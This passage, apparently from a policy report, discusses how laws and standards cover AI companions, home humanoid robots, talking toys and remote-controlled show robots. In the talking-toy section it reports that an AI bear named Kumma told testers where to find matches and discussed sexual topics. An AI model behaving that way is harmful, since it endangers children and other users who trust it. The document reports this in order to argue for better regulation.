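Some states regulate AI companions. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to respond to signs of suicidal thinking and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human. California's law, in force since January 2026, has similar requirements and adds reminders every three hours for users known to be children. California's law exempts simple voice assistants, but only if they neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke an emotional response. A robot that remembers a child's birthday and tells her it missed her would have trouble qualifying.

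### A home humanoid

A humanoid that fetches and tidies fits the 2014 standard's category of mobile servant robot. If it walks on two legs, ISO 25785-1 would describe its main physical hazard, but it does not apply in homes. Prather and Keller's group thinks humanoids need an accepted safety standard before anyone uses them around the public or untrained people, so by that test, selling them for homes now is premature.

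The EU's Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if they come under certain other laws, including the one for radio equipment. Almost any home robot has Wi-Fi, which brings it under the radio equipment law, so a maker might argue that its humanoid is an excluded appliance, like a robot vacuum. The other laws still require the robot to be safe, but they cover autonomy and supervision in less detail. It would make little sense for a 30 kg robot with arms to face weaker rules because it works in a kitchen instead of a factory, so the Commission should settle whether home humanoids count as appliances before they become common.

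Legal coverage of the remote expert is also weak. The AI Act requires a company to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, but not when a human is operating the robot remotely. European data protection law would normally require the company to disclose who receives people's video, but no law in the table sets a minimum level of training for the expert or a maximum delay on the connection. Early customers in the United States will have less protection before sale, so they would depend mostly on recalls and lawsuits after an injury.

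### A talking toy

A talking toy falls outside ISO 13482, because both the 2014 edition and the 2024 draft exclude robot toys. Toy laws partly fill this gap by covering sharp edges, small parts, batteries and toxic materials in detail, but they were not written for toys that make up their own sentences.

In November 2025, the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, reported that a talking bear called Kumma had told testers where to find matches and discussed sexual topics. The maker temporarily withdrew the bear. A laboratory test of whether the bear's eyes stay attached would not have detected these responses.

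Of the three products, the toy has the most rules for its physical design, but its main risk comes from what it says. From 1 August 2030, the EU's new Toy Safety Regulation will require makers to consider children's mental health. AI in toys remains in the group of products with a 2028 deadline under the AI Act. Even then, the Act's high-risk rules may not cover a storytelling chatbot, because they depend on whether the AI counts as a safety component and whether the toy needs an outside assessment.

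A maker could also avoid calling its robot a toy. In the EU, a toy is a product intended at least partly for play by children under 14, so a plush robot for lonely adults is not a toy, even if their grandchildren play with it. ISO 13482 might then apply, and the maker would have to consider the grandchildren as foreseeable users.

### A remote-controlled show robot

Standards cover the show robot least well. A humanoid like the one that kicked a boy in Xinjiang fits none of the three categories of personal care robot in the 2014 standard. ISO 25785-1 would exclude it because the public is present, and would also exclude it if an operator controls all of its travel. The revised ISO 13482 could cover it as a professional service robot, but its requirements would apply to the maker and supplier, and only the organiser can put up a barrier, which is the most useful protection.

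The Machinery Regulation would apply to many such robots if they were sold in Europe. It excludes equipment made specifically for fairgrounds and amusement parks, but that exclusion probably doesn't cover a general-purpose humanoid. However, the regulation's requirements concern the robot's design and instructions, so a maker could comply by writing "keep spectators three metres away" in the manual, even if the operator never reads it.

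The operator still has legal duties. China's Civil Code makes the managers of entertainment venues and organisers of public events liable if they fail to keep people reasonably safe, and a park that lets children crowd around a kicking robot may well have breached this duty. Such general duties apply to any dangerous show, but courts usually decide what they require after someone has been hurt. A short rule for robot shows could specify the precautions in advance. It could set a minimum distance based on the robot's speed and reach, and require a barrier, a trained operator and a second person with an independent way to stop the robot. Such a rule would not need to wait for agreement on how to test a humanoid's balance.
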